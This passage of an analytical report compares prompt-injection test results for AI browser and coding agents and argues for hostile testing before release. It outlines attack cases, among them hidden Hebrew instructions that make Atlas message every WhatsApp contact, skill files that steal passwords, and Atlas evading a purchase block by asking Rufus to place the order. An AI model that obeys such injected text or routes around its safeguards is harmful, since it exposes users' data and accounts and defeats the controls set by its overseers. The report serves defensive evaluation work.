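| August 2025 | Not named | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Program with 100 attempts per environment | Attacks the model encountered | 8.0% | 1.4% |
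| Early 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | Program making repeated attempts | Scenarios | 1.29%, safeguards not specified | |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Red-teamers' attacks, 10 attempts in each of 129 environments | Attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Same as for Opus 4.8 | Attempts | 3.70% | 0% |

Only the last two rows come from the same test, so the column without safeguards doesn't show a single trend. If it did, it would mean that Claude became much safer, then suddenly far more dangerous, then safer again.

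Even within that test, the comparison depends on whether one counts successful attempts or broken scenarios. Attackers succeeded in 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, which makes Opus 5 look about four times as vulnerable. But they broke nearly the same number of the 129 scenarios, 11 for Opus 5 and nine for Sonnet 5.

Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test in its system card. But the browser test with auto mode on has already reached zero successful attacks, so it can no longer show whether a newer model is more resistant.

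### Old safeguards against new attacks

According to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic retired its original browser test because none of its attacks still succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without added safeguards. Anthropic also ran an older model, Opus 4.5, on the red-teamers' new attacks, using the strongest safeguards of November 2025. The model failed 16.7% of the time, compared with the 1.4% that Anthropic had published for it in November 2025, which shows how much the test had changed.

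Stronger attacks may not explain all of this twelvefold rise. Anthropic ran the November test without extended thinking and the later one with it. The scoring also changed, from a language model judge to a program that checks the result. But the effect of the safeguards suggests that stronger attacks were the main cause.

| Safeguards | Test and model | Success rate without them | Success rate with them | Share of successes they prevented |
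|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | August 2025, model not named | 23.6% | 11.2% | 53% |
| August 2025 | November 2025, Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 22% |
| November 2025 | November 2025, Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% | 83% |
| November 2025 | Red-teamers' attacks, Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% | 5% |

Both times, the safeguards prevented a much larger share of attacks in the test published with them than in the next one. The defences that had done so well on AgentDojo also prevented a much smaller share when Wang and colleagues tested them in MetaPI. A safeguard's measured benefit, like the success rate, depends on the set of attacks used.

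No single factor can convert old scores into new ones, because models and safeguards differ in which attacks they resist. Without safeguards, Opus 4.5's rate went from 8.0% on the old test to 17.6% on the new one, a factor of 2.2. With safeguards, the factor is 12. Opus 5's rate without safeguards went from zero to 3.8%, so no factor works for it.

A sound comparison tests two products on the same attacks. On the red-teamers' test, the attack success rate fell from 16.7% for Opus 4.5 with its old safeguards to zero for Opus 5 with the current ones. In the published series, the same two products appear to show a much smaller improvement, from 1.4% to zero.

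However, the new zero may not last, just as the 1.4% did not. Anthropic adds attacks that succeed against current models to a library, which it uses to train later models and safeguards. It keeps the 129 environments out of training, but other attacks by the same red-teamers may be similar enough that training on them helps models resist the test attacks. Fable 5 already has an attack success rate of 0.3% with every safeguard on. Anthropic checked these successes by hand and says all were in low-severity scenarios.

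The computer-use tests went through the same change earlier. Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero against Shade in November 2025, but a few months later Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.6 put the same model's rate at 28.0% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. The card also shows that Opus 4.6 was no weaker than Opus 4.5. On the same attacks, its rate was lower with one attempt, at 17.8%, and the same with 200.

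### One model in four settings

Even on a single day, a model's resistance to prompt injection differs from one test to another. The table shows results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, all with extended thinking on and no added safeguards. The first results column gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, and the other three give the share of attempts that succeeded.

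| Model | Gray Swan benchmark | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 ranks last of the four models on the Gray Swan benchmark but first in the browser. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it noted the model's result on an external Gray Swan benchmark, the best so far. Anyone who chose a browser agent on that basis would have picked a model that attackers could hijack in 71 of 129 browser scenarios. Auto mode reduced that number to zero for Mythos 5 too, so the difference matters most to developers who use the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

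Changing one option can also help in one setting and hurt in another. In the browser, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 was 31.5% with extended thinking on and 17.8% with it off. In coding, turning thinking on lowered the rate from 17.44% to 7.03%. A developer who tested only coding and then turned thinking on everywhere would have made the browser agent easier to hijack.

### What other developers publish

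Comparing companies is harder because most publish much less. In spring 2026, VentureBeat went through the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found no figure from the other three to compare with Anthropic's browser results.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection only for connectors, which link the model to outside services. VentureBeat reports that the model scored 0.963 for robustness to known attacks, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 with thinking. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the share that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. This comparison between OpenAI's own models is more useful than one with Opus 5, whose rate in the browser without safeguards was also 3.7%. That match is meaningless because OpenAI used attacks it already knew, while the Opus 5 test used new attacks by professionals in a different kind of product.

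VentureBeat found that Google claimed stronger resistance to prompt injection for Gemini 3 but gave no number. Google's separate report on severe risks included red-teaming, but not for prompt injection. Meta published results for LlamaFirewall, a set of protections that developers can put around a model. LlamaFirewall cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo, a public set of tests, from 17.6% to 1.75%. This result measures the protections, not the resistance of a Meta product.

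Anthropic's card for Opus 5 partly fills the gap with results for other companies' models on the Gray Swan benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.8% against GPT-5.5, and between 20.0% and 43.9% against three versions of GPT-5.6, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may have included safeguards. Any such safeguards could only have favoured the competitors, so they don't explain Claude's lead.

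Contestants had attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro directly in the competition that supplied the benchmark's attacks, and Anthropic warns that the model's score isn't comparable. The ranking also combines coding, computer use and other tools. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 changed places between settings, so the combined ranking is weak evidence about which company has the safest browser agent.

### Saban's attempt to repeat published attacks

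Research papers often report attack success rates of 42% to 98%, much higher than those developers report. Saban tested whether attacks like these still work on newer models. He built eight imitation websites, including a bank, a forum and a shop, and wrote 56 attacks by hand from the descriptions in published papers. Each attack contains a marker, such as an invented employee number or web address, and a program checks whether the agent types it, opens it or makes some other targeted change.

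Saban's benchmark has 793 runs, 564 of them short tasks with Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which were already old. About 6.5% of the attacks in those 564 runs succeeded, all by persuading the agent to stop work, for instance with a notice that the task was already complete. These successes show that his program can detect one kind of working attack. On longer tasks with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both since superseded, no attacks succeeded in 140 runs.

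Saban also varied the system prompt for Sonnet 4.6. No attack succeeded, even when the prompt told the agent to follow instructions and notices on the page. He reasonably infers that the resistance comes from the model's training rather than a protective prompt, though only 24 runs support this.

Saban's total of 140 runs excludes a banking task because the correct balance changed during the experiment. That task produced the only two successful attacks in the original 158 runs, and both merely stopped the agent. The attack runs he lists for each stage add up to 136, so the total may include a few runs with no attack.

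Only 40 of the runs used the ten attacks modelled most closely on particular papers, one for each combination of attack, task and model. GPT-5.4 couldn't reliably do one of the two tasks. Excluding runs in which the agent couldn't do the ordinary task leaves 28, and no successful attacks in 28 independent trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to 12.3%. Syros and colleagues' MUZZLE searches for a different attack on each agent, but Saban represented it with a single fixed text, run twice.

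Saban then tried an automated attacker, which added strings of random words and word fragments to five of his attacks. It had five tries at each of 20 combinations of attack, task and model, at a total cost of about $10, and never succeeded. The program was supposed to improve by keeping whatever worked best, but its only feedback was whether the whole attack had succeeded. Since none did, its choices stayed random throughout. Saban acknowledges that this doesn't rule out success by a trained attacker or one with more tries.

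His paper also reports some successful attacks outside the main result. When he repeated a published test of attacks that the agent sees in screenshots, the newer models started to follow one of 30 pop-ups and five of 20 malicious texts within the page. The rate for malicious texts, 25%, is well above zero, although most of the five only got the agent to open the attacker's address and might not count under the stricter standard of completing the attacker's goal.

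### Why the old attacks failed

Saban's explanation is that earlier attackers used reinforcement learning, which finds strange wording that safety training doesn't cover, while attacks in ordinary prose resemble those the models have learned to reject. This fits RL-Hammer, whose trained attacker was free to drift from natural language, but not several other papers. Evtimov and colleagues used fixed templates in WASP, and Korgul and colleagues built TRAP's attacks by combining known methods of persuasion.

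The results for Sonnet 4.6 are better evidence against the explanation. The model resisted all of Saban's attacks, but professional red-teamers succeeded against it in 50.7% of attempts on Anthropic's 129 environments, according to VentureBeat. Two security companies, Zenity and LayerX, have also hijacked finished products by hand. Skilled people apparently don't need an optimising program to beat these models. Saban's score of zero is therefore better read as the result of one person's attempt to reconstruct attacks from their descriptions.

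Saban also checked whether anyone could reproduce the original results of six papers. By his count, four combined a retired target model with unreleased attack text, so nobody could rerun the same attacks on the same model. His own study was also affected by a model's retirement. He had planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a link to earlier studies, but Anthropic had withdrawn it.

But the count is hard to reconcile with his own table, where only WASP's target is entirely unavailable and the other three have at least some targets that still work. His entry for WASP is also doubtful. He marks its text as unreleased, but IPI-proxy's library includes WASP's attacks, and Nikolić and colleagues reran the originals on recent models.

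Saban works at Patronus AI, a company that tests AI systems and so stands to gain if buyers distrust published scores. He has released his own attacks, code and logs so that others can check his results. He asks other researchers to do the same, by releasing either their attack text or the program that generates it.

### The same models in a coding tool

Saban tested the same two models as coding agents, using malicious skill files. A skill file contains instructions and commands for a certain kind of work, and an agent loads it at the start of a session. His files were meant to make the agent send private code or passwords to an attacker. The most effective file against Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 40 of 40 runs, and the most effective against GPT-5.4 succeeded in 79 of 100.

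Attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 40 of 120 runs across three files. All 40 successes came from one file, which hid the theft in a long checklist of legitimate steps. The other two files failed in all 80 runs. Sonnet 4.6 therefore had one severe weakness to this kind of file, not a general tendency to obey malicious files. GPT-5.4 was more broadly vulnerable, with attacks succeeding in 227 of 340 runs across six files.

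Saban concludes too broadly that developers have protected the browser, which researchers test heavily, and neglected coding. One coding test gives an attack success rate of 100%, but Anthropic's card for Sonnet 4.6 reports that Shade never succeeded against the model in coding with extended thinking on, even with 200 attempts per scenario.

The more important difference is probably how the attack reaches the agent. The agent is meant to follow instructions in a skill file but only to read a web page. An agent that refused all instructions in skill files would be useless to the people who install them. Saban says that only the attack surface changed between his two tests, but the tasks changed too, and a language model judged the coding runs. His result is a good reason to test skill files separately, but it doesn't show that the resistance measured in the browser isn't real.

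### Injections from real websites

It is also unclear how far detectors' scores carry over, because developers have usually trained and scored them on injections that researchers invented. Perplexity's first BrowseSafe benchmark had 14,719 pages and used synthetic injections. Its successor, described in *BrowseSafe++*, has 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in that one contains an injection. In 32,187 pairs, the injection comes from a website that Perplexity's deployed browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the wording of these injections but rewrote the pages around them to remove personal details.

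If the attacked pages in a test are mostly forums and the clean ones mostly news, a detector can score well by recognising forums. Pairing each attacked page with a matching clean one prevents this common kind of false success, because the detector can only tell the two apart by the injection.

The strongest general-purpose models caught most injections but raised many false alarms. Depending on the page format, GPT-6 Astra flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of clean pages and GPT-5.5 flagged 19.1% to 21.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged under 5% but missed more attacks. Perplexity's own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, had the best overall score and flagged 1.35% of clean pages in HTML, but 7.40% in Markdown, a simplified text format. The researchers had trained it on other pages from the same collection, which gave it an advantage over the general-purpose models.

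Page format also changed which attacks the models detected. Moving from HTML to Markdown barely affected detection of text that openly told the agent to ignore its instructions, but it lowered detection of subtler attempts to change the agent's preferences by roughly 14 to 16 percentage points. A detector's HTML score therefore may not hold for an agent that reads Markdown.

The main scores combine synthetic and real injections, so they don't show how much accuracy a detector loses between the two, but the way the researchers collected the pages offers a hint. Three language models voted on whether each candidate contained a genuine injection. All 7,297 of the older synthetic examples passed, but only 5.3% of about 1.09 million pages from real sites did. Synthetic injections seem to be unusually clear examples, while real sites contain a lot of harmless text that looks suspicious.

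Even the real injections in the collection are probably easier to detect than those an agent will encounter. To be included, an injection had to trigger Perplexity's existing classifier or match one of 25 text patterns, and then receive at least four of six votes, so the benchmark excludes attacks missed at either stage. GPT-5.5 was one of the voting models and also one of the detectors under test, which may have favoured it.

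Accuracy on these pages also doesn't carry over directly to ordinary browsing, because half the test pages contain an injection. If only one page in 1,000 contained one, BrowseSafe-Guard at its HTML rates would raise about 14 false alarms for each injection it caught, and GPT-5.5 would raise about 215. About 7% of BrowseSafe-Guard's alarms would then be correct, compared with nearly 99% in the benchmark.

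A developer can't assume that an agent will resist attacks just because its underlying model is good at detecting them. In one study, researchers had 15 models carry out a task on each attacked page and separately asked the same models whether the page contained an injection. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had correctly identified that injection in the separate test.

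Scores for the same model can differ widely within one study. Another language model judged that Sonnet 5 both recognised and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages. That is almost ten times the success rate of the original injections in the study's adaptive experiment, which used a stricter check of whether the attacker's goal was met. After attackers revised the injections, their success rate in that experiment reached 30.66%, but this figure combines two kinds of goal. They succeeded in 40.57% of tasks where the goal was to make Sonnet 5 give a false or manipulated answer, but in only 7.90% of tasks where the goal was to make it change something, such as a file or a message.

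### When a score carries over

A score for one model is poor evidence about another, even one from the same company and the same month, as Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 show. Comparing two models requires results from the same attacks, with the same number of attempts and the same rule for success. A developer that introduces a new test should also run its previous model on it, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5. Researchers can help by releasing their attacks, so that others can run them on the next model after the original target is no longer available.

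For the same model, a score can carry over from one website to another if the agent receives the page in the same format, the attacker can write in the same kinds of place, and the possible harm is similar. A result from a test forum is useful evidence about a similar forum, much weaker evidence about a shop where the attacker can add buttons, and almost no evidence about skill files. The attackers also need to be comparable. A rate for attacks copied from real websites may be a fair guide to what an agent meets on an ordinary day, but not to what a determined attacker could do.

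A score for a finished product applies only to the version the developer tested. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says, in a paragraph about Opus 4.8, that the current configuration reduces attack success to less than 0.08%. Fable 5, which users can choose in the same extension, has a published rate of 0.3%. Anthropic also warns that the risk is not zero.

The product's permissions can change too. In August 2025 the extension blocked financial sites and asked for approval before high-risk actions unless the user had opted into autonomous mode. It now asks permission before opening financial sites, and the newer version of its side panel is set by default to approve actions it judges safe. The success rate has fallen, but a successful attack may now reach more, so the two rates alone don't show how much the risk to a user has changed.

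Developers who build their own agents have to be the most careful with published scores. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic's API provides its models without the safeguards in Claude in Chrome and Cowork. For a company that built a browser agent on Opus 4.8 this way, the relevant starting point was 31.5%, not 0.5%. The company's own safeguards might have lowered that rate, but it could find out by how much only by testing its own product.

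## Why test before release rather than after?

A company that builds a browser agent can learn the agent's attack success rate by attacking it before release, or it can wait for strangers to attack it afterwards. Break-it-first, a descriptive label rather than an established term, means trying to break the agent before release and using the result to decide what to release. Running a hostile test suite early doesn't help users if the developer ships the same product whatever the result.

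### From tiger teams to contests

In penetration testing, specialists try to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. The practice began in the 1960s, when organisations first let many people share one machine over communication lines. By the 1970s the US government and its contractors were using "tiger teams", which broke into nearly every system they attacked.

Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that an early vulnerability assessment found significant flaws in Multics, a multi-user operating system, although it was more secure than other systems of its day. They thought the individual flaws mattered much less than the demonstration that malicious software could subvert the protection mechanism itself. The improvements that followed made Multics suitable for a relatively benign setting. The open web is more hostile, so fixing a list of known flaws may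 not be enough for a browser agent.

In 1983 the US Department of Defense issued criteria for judging a system's security before choosing it to handle classified information. The criteria let buyers reject a weak system before anyone depended on it.

In *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019) describe three contests they ran in 2015 and 2016 with 156 teams. Each contest had three phases of about two weeks. Teams first wrote a program to a specification, such as a pair of programs imitating a bank and a cash machine. Other teams then studied the source code and submitted test cases that exposed defects. Finally, the builders repaired what they could. A builder's total combined a "ship" score, for correctness and speed at the end of the first phase, with a "resilience" score that started at zero and fell with each distinct defect. A security flaw lost the builder four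 times as many points as an ordinary bug.

Keeping the two scores separate showed a trade-off. Programs in C or C++ tended to score higher at the end of the building phase, but they were 11 times as likely to have a reported security flaw as programs in statically type-safe languages, which rule out many kinds of error in advance. The teams chose their own languages, so the choice of language may not have caused the difference. Still, a team can't easily change its language during a two-week repair phase, and a choice made on the first day may determine how much there is to repair. Parker and colleagues also found that teams who had built a successful program were better at finding security flaws in other people's. An agent's own developers should therefore be useful attackers, alongside outsiders.

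*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) applied the same cycle to programs that detect offensive language in conversations. People wrote offensive messages that the detector missed, the researchers trained it on those messages, and the cycle began again. The new messages contained less swearing and more figurative language and negation, and the retrained detectors were harder to fool. A developer can run such a cycle before or after release, but after release other people are using the product in the meantime.

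### Four reasons to test first

Agents face hostile text from the day they are released. Within two days of the launch of Atlas, Fortune (2025) reported that several people had already shared successful injections against it. These were demonstrations, but criminals can prepare attacks before a launch too. Gray Swan's competition showed that text that hijacks one agent often works on another, and such text may already be on the web.

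Fixing an agent after release can't undo some of the harm it has already done. If a prompt injection leads an agent to send a resignation letter in the user's name, the developer can retrain the model the next day, but the user's employer will already have read the letter. Retraining also can't take back leaked messages or restore deleted files that have no backup.

Permissions are easier to change before anyone depends on them. A developer who decides before launch that an agent shouldn't read local files can remove the permission without disrupting anyone's work. After launch, some users will have built routines around it, and the developer has to weigh their complaints against a danger that most of them have never encountered. This argument seems right, but it is based on how people behave with software in general, and nobody has measured the effect for browser agents.

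A flaw in a released agent reaches all users at once. Copies of a product generally run the same model with the same instructions, so an attack that works on one person's agent will probably work on many others. But the developer can also send a repair to everyone, so the damage depends on how long the flaw remains before then.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people run a million agent sessions a day and one in 10,000 meets an attack, for a total of 100 attacks a day. Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 23.6% for its browser agent in August 2025, before adding new mitigations. At that rate, about 24 attacks would succeed each day, compared with one at a success rate of 1%.

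If testing before release would have lowered the rate from 23.6% to 1%, it would have prevented 100 × (0.236 − 0.01) × *T* hijacks, or about 23*T*, where *T* is the number of days the weakness would otherwise have stayed open. That is about 90 hijacks over four days, or about 2,100 over 93 days.

Repairing a flaw after release can take days or months. On 4 June 2026, the security firm Zenity reported a flaw in ChatGPT that let an attacker create an agent inside a victim's company with one click. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider*, OpenAI resolved it within four days by removing a parameter from a web address. A repair to Perplexity's browser, Comet, took longer. Particle.news' *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix* dates Zenity's report to 22 October 2025 and the first fix to 23 January 2026. Neither repair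 time includes the period between release and the flaw's discovery.

The ChatGPT flaw was a conventional software bug with an obvious fix, while the Comet attack used the access to local files that the agent had for ordinary work. The case for testing before release is stronger for permissions than for bugs that a developer can fix in an afternoon, provided that someone honest reports them.

### What Zenity found after release

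Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, attacked five products already in use and presented the results on 5 August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp* reports more than 20 issues, and NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts* reports around 20. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes six families of attack but gives no total.

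| Product | What the attacks achieved | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Copied the user's Gmail, shared the whole Google Drive, took over Slack, X and Claude accounts | Classed the reports as "informative" |
| Comet | Read local files, took over a password manager, gained control of the computer | Blocked file access, after which Zenity bypassed the block twice |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Sent phishing messages to WhatsApp contacts, gave the attacker access to private code | Said it had deployed an update |
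| Gemini in Chrome | Deleted live servers, gained control of the computer | Reportedly patched every flaw |
| Edge with Copilot | Leaked the browsing history, corrupted a database | Reportedly left some flaws unpatched |

In the WhatsApp attack, the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. The linked page contained hidden instructions to message all of the user's contacts. The researchers wrote the instructions in Hebrew because, according to Gulf News, the product's filters could catch only threats in English. The message asked each contact to sign up too, so the attack could spread from one user to the next.

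In a second experiment, OpenAI's safeguards worked as designed and stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon. Atlas then bypassed them by sending the request to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, which placed the order. The request looked like a normal one from a customer, and nobody had injected anything into Rufus.

Press accounts disagree about which product did best. SC Media wrote that only Gemini in Chrome did well and that only Google had patched everything. The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* reported that the researchers found the most protections in Atlas. These accounts could both be true, since a product can have many protections while its vendor leaves reported flaws open. Zenity doesn't rank the products, but given its own account, the praise for Gemini seems too generous. SC Media says the researchers couldn't get Gemini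 to interfere with local files, but Zenity describes gaining control of a victim's machine through Gemini and a Jupyter notebook, a tool for running code in a browser. In *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026), Zenity's cofounder and chief technology officer, says that some agents made the attackers' work much harder, but he doesn't name them.

Sources also disagree on whether OpenAI fixed the problem. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* said that the findings on Atlas and Claude remained unpatched, and that Atlas had no easy patch because the attack used the agent's core ability to read pages and act on them. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by The Indian Express said the company had deployed an update for the issue earlier in the year and had extended the protections to its new ChatGPT app. The update may have stopped the demonstrated attack without removing the underlying weakness, which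 would explain both statements.

Anthropic's label, "informative", generally means that a company accepts a report as useful but doesn't think it describes a flaw that needs fixing. Zenity says that some vendors patched quickly while others treated the behaviour as intended. Bargury partly agrees with the vendors that didn't see a flaw. He calls the access his team exploited "design choices, not vulnerabilities", but blames the vendors for those choices.

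OpenAI acknowledged Zenity's findings on Atlas, and Perplexity changed Comet in response, which supports Zenity's claim that the attacks worked. Zenity did have a commercial reason to make the danger vivid, and it announced $125 million in new funding the same week. The demonstrations show that each outcome was possible in a product people were using, but Zenity doesn't say how many attempts each one took, so they don't give an attack success rate.

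### LayerX's puzzle

LayerX, a browser security company, tested six products with the same attack and published the result in June 2026. Its researchers built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, so an agent could win only by accepting that the usual rules didn't apply. The last step was to open another page and copy its contents. That page led to the user's work account on GitHub, and all six agents copied login credentials and passed them to the attacker. The credentials were a harmless text file that the researchers had planted.

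| Product | Reported | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou, Genspark and Sigma | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude extension for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

These outcomes come only from LayerX's own account. Mascellino (2026) asked the vendors for comment but reported no replies in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. LayerX also has a commercial interest in these results, and has since announced its acquisition by Akamai, a large internet security company. As with Zenity's attacks, six successes on one page show that the weakness was common but not how often a typical attack would succeed.

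Testers could have found much of this before launch, because it follows from access the developers chose to give the agent. Anyone reviewing an agent's permissions would ask what happens if a misled agent opens the local files, the browsing history, or a service running on the user's own computer. Testing a filter in a second language doesn't require knowledge of future users either. Rufus is a harder case, because OpenAI would have had to anticipate that people could use another company's assistant to get around OpenAI's own control.

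A vendor may know about a weakness and release the product anyway. According to Quartz, OpenAI's chief information security officer publicly described prompt injection as an unsolved problem, and the company still launched Atlas. Finding a weakness early protects users only if someone has the authority to hold back the affected feature.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two months after Atlas launched, described an attempt to find weaknesses before criminals did. The company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to hijack the Atlas agent. The attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent against the draft and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model can revise and retest the draft several times before settling on a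 final version. Outsiders don't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI's attacking model learns more from each failure than a real attacker would.

The program found attacks that took tens or hundreds of steps, including strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one attack, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the successful attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it, and released the new version to all Atlas users.

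OpenAI gives no attack success rate from before or after this update, so readers can't tell how much it helped. Zenity reported its attacks on Atlas the following month, but may have developed them on the older version.

The attacking program practised on OpenAI's own model in OpenAI's own simulator, so a developer with such a program ready can run the same search before launch. After release, real attackers supply more techniques, which OpenAI says it can feed into the same cycle.

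### Objections

Before releasing a browser agent, developers should test for the weaknesses they can foresee. Testers can check each thing the agent can read, change or send without guessing what tasks users will give it. They can't foresee every way people will use it, which is a good reason to keep testing after release as well. Users will connect the agent to password managers, company tools and other firms' assistants, and an attacker needs only one combination that the testers missed. Zenity, for instance, used a 16-year-old browser feature to plant false entries in the browsing history.

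A trial with a small group of users should come after the hostile test, to learn what the test can't show. It provides real inboxes, real working habits and evidence of whether people read confirmation prompts or click through them. Anthropic began with a trial of 1,000 users. But a small trial measures rare attacks poorly. If 1,000 people each run ten sessions a day and one session in 10,000 meets an attack, the whole group meets one attack a day. Over 90 days, an agent with an attack success rate of 23.6% would be hijacked about 21 times, which the developer might notice. An agent with a rate of 1% would have a 40% chance of never being hijacked. Hijacks are easy to miss when the agent still finishes the user's task. A trial also puts the users' contacts at risk of receiving phishing messages, and they haven't agreed to take part.

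Passing a test can also make everyone less careful. Developers may stop looking for weaknesses, and buyers may read a low score as a guarantee, although Opus 4.5's score rose from 1.4% to 16.7% when Anthropic tried stronger attacks. A threshold makes this worse by giving the developer a reason to prefer a weak attacker. These problems are serious, but skipping the test wouldn't make anyone's estimate of the risk more accurate. The remedy is to set the attacker's budget and the limits in advance, have people who aren't responsible for the launch date run the test, and publish the budget and limits with the score. The tiger teams are a useful precedent because their clients learned most when a team broke in, whereas a failed attempt would have shown only that one particular team couldn't.

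Delaying a release also leaves people without a useful product, and some may switch to a competitor that has tested less, which could leave them worse protected than an imperfect early release would have. In the illustrative calculation, users lose 30 million sessions during a 30-day delay. The delay prevents one hijack for every 14,000 lost sessions if the weakness would have stayed open for 93 days, but only one for every 330,000 if it would have stayed open for four days. Most people would give up 14,000 sessions to prevent the loss of a password vault, but few would give up 330,000 to prevent a changed display setting. The right delay therefore depends on how severe the harm would be and how quickly the developer can repair the product. A developer can also reduce the number of lost sessions by holding back one permission instead of the whole product, for example by releasing an agent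 that summarises pages while it repairs the one that sends email. Developers would still face pressure from less careful competitors, which one company can't do much about by itself.

The strongest objection to this testing is that if prompt injection can't be eliminated, testers will always find more successful attacks, and the money would be better spent on limiting what a hijacked agent can do. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Trail of Bits, which broke several agentic browsers, traces the weaknesses to inadequate isolation between the agent and the user's other sites and data. SC Media quotes Bargury's view that instructions telling a model how to behave are mostly useless and that developers should put limits in code. The programming contests also support the objection, since the safest programs were mostly those whose builders had chosen a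 safer language at the start.

This objection is largely right about where the effort should go, but attackers can break restrictions too. After Perplexity blocked Comet from opening local files, Zenity got past the block twice by changing how the address was written. Gemini and Edge had limits meant to stop their agents from opening services on the user's own computer, and Zenity quickly bypassed those as well. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts what ChatGPT can do to protect users' data. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported in November that a flaw in the preview of web code had let specially crafted content bypass the mode and extract private chats. OpenAI has patched the flaw.

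Restrictions in code also benefit most from early testing. Testers need many attempts to measure a model's resistance to injection, but a rule in code generally blocks a given address every time or never, so a gap is easy to reproduce and to retest after a fix. Testers can look for these gaps without any injection, much as Roesner and Kohlbrenner did when they examined permissions.

### A release gate

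A release gate is a set of conditions, written by the developer before testing, that determines which features users receive. The table shows one possible gate, with illustrative numbers, for the four severity levels in the earlier scale. The attacker is an adaptive program that is given the product's identity and 200 attempts at each scenario, with the product's safeguards on. A scenario counts as broken if any attempt succeeds.

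| Severity | Example | Condition for release | If the agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes a display setting | Under 5% of attempts succeed | Release and schedule a repair |
| 2 | Sends a stray email to a stranger | Under 1% of attempts succeed | Require the user's approval for that action |
| 3 | Reveals a private message | None of 59 scenarios broken | Withhold access to that kind of site |
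| 4 | Gives a stranger lasting control of an account | None of 299 scenarios broken, and a limit in code holds even if the attacker controls the model | Withhold the permission |

The more scenarios a developer tests without a break, the lower the failure rate they can claim. If 59 scenarios are a fair sample and the attacker breaks none, the developer can say with 95% confidence that this attacker could break fewer than 5% of similar scenarios. With 299 scenarios, the developer can say fewer than 1%.

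The level 4 condition requires 59,800 runs. In the ANGLER experiments, 900 runs took 16 to 75 hours one after another. At that speed, the 59,800 runs would take 11 to 50 hours with 100 scenarios running at once. Computer time is a small part of the delay, because writing 299 different scenarios and fixing the flaws the attacker finds would take far longer. However, the developer can reuse the scenarios for later versions.

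A release gate also needs a minimum success rate on benign tasks, or an agent that refuses everything would pass. Any fix for a failure must hold up under attack. Zenity says its attack on Claude in Chrome worked even in the mode that asks the user before acting, so a confirmation prompt should count as a fix only after the attacker has tried and failed to bypass it.

An agent that passes its pre-release tests should be given access in stages. Atlas launched with features that could support this. Fortune described a logged-out mode, in which the agent can't access the user's accounts, and a Watch Mode meant to keep the user attentive on sensitive sites. OpenAI advises people to use the logged-out mode when a task doesn't need an account, and otherwise to sign in only to the sites the task needs, but it leaves that decision to the user. Under a staged release, every agent would start logged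 out, then gain access to sites the user names one at a time, and only later to email or payments. LayerX similarly recommends restrictive defaults, with the user's confirmation required before an agent reads anything from a signed-in account. Each stage would have its own test, because testing an agent without email access can't establish whether it would send email safely.

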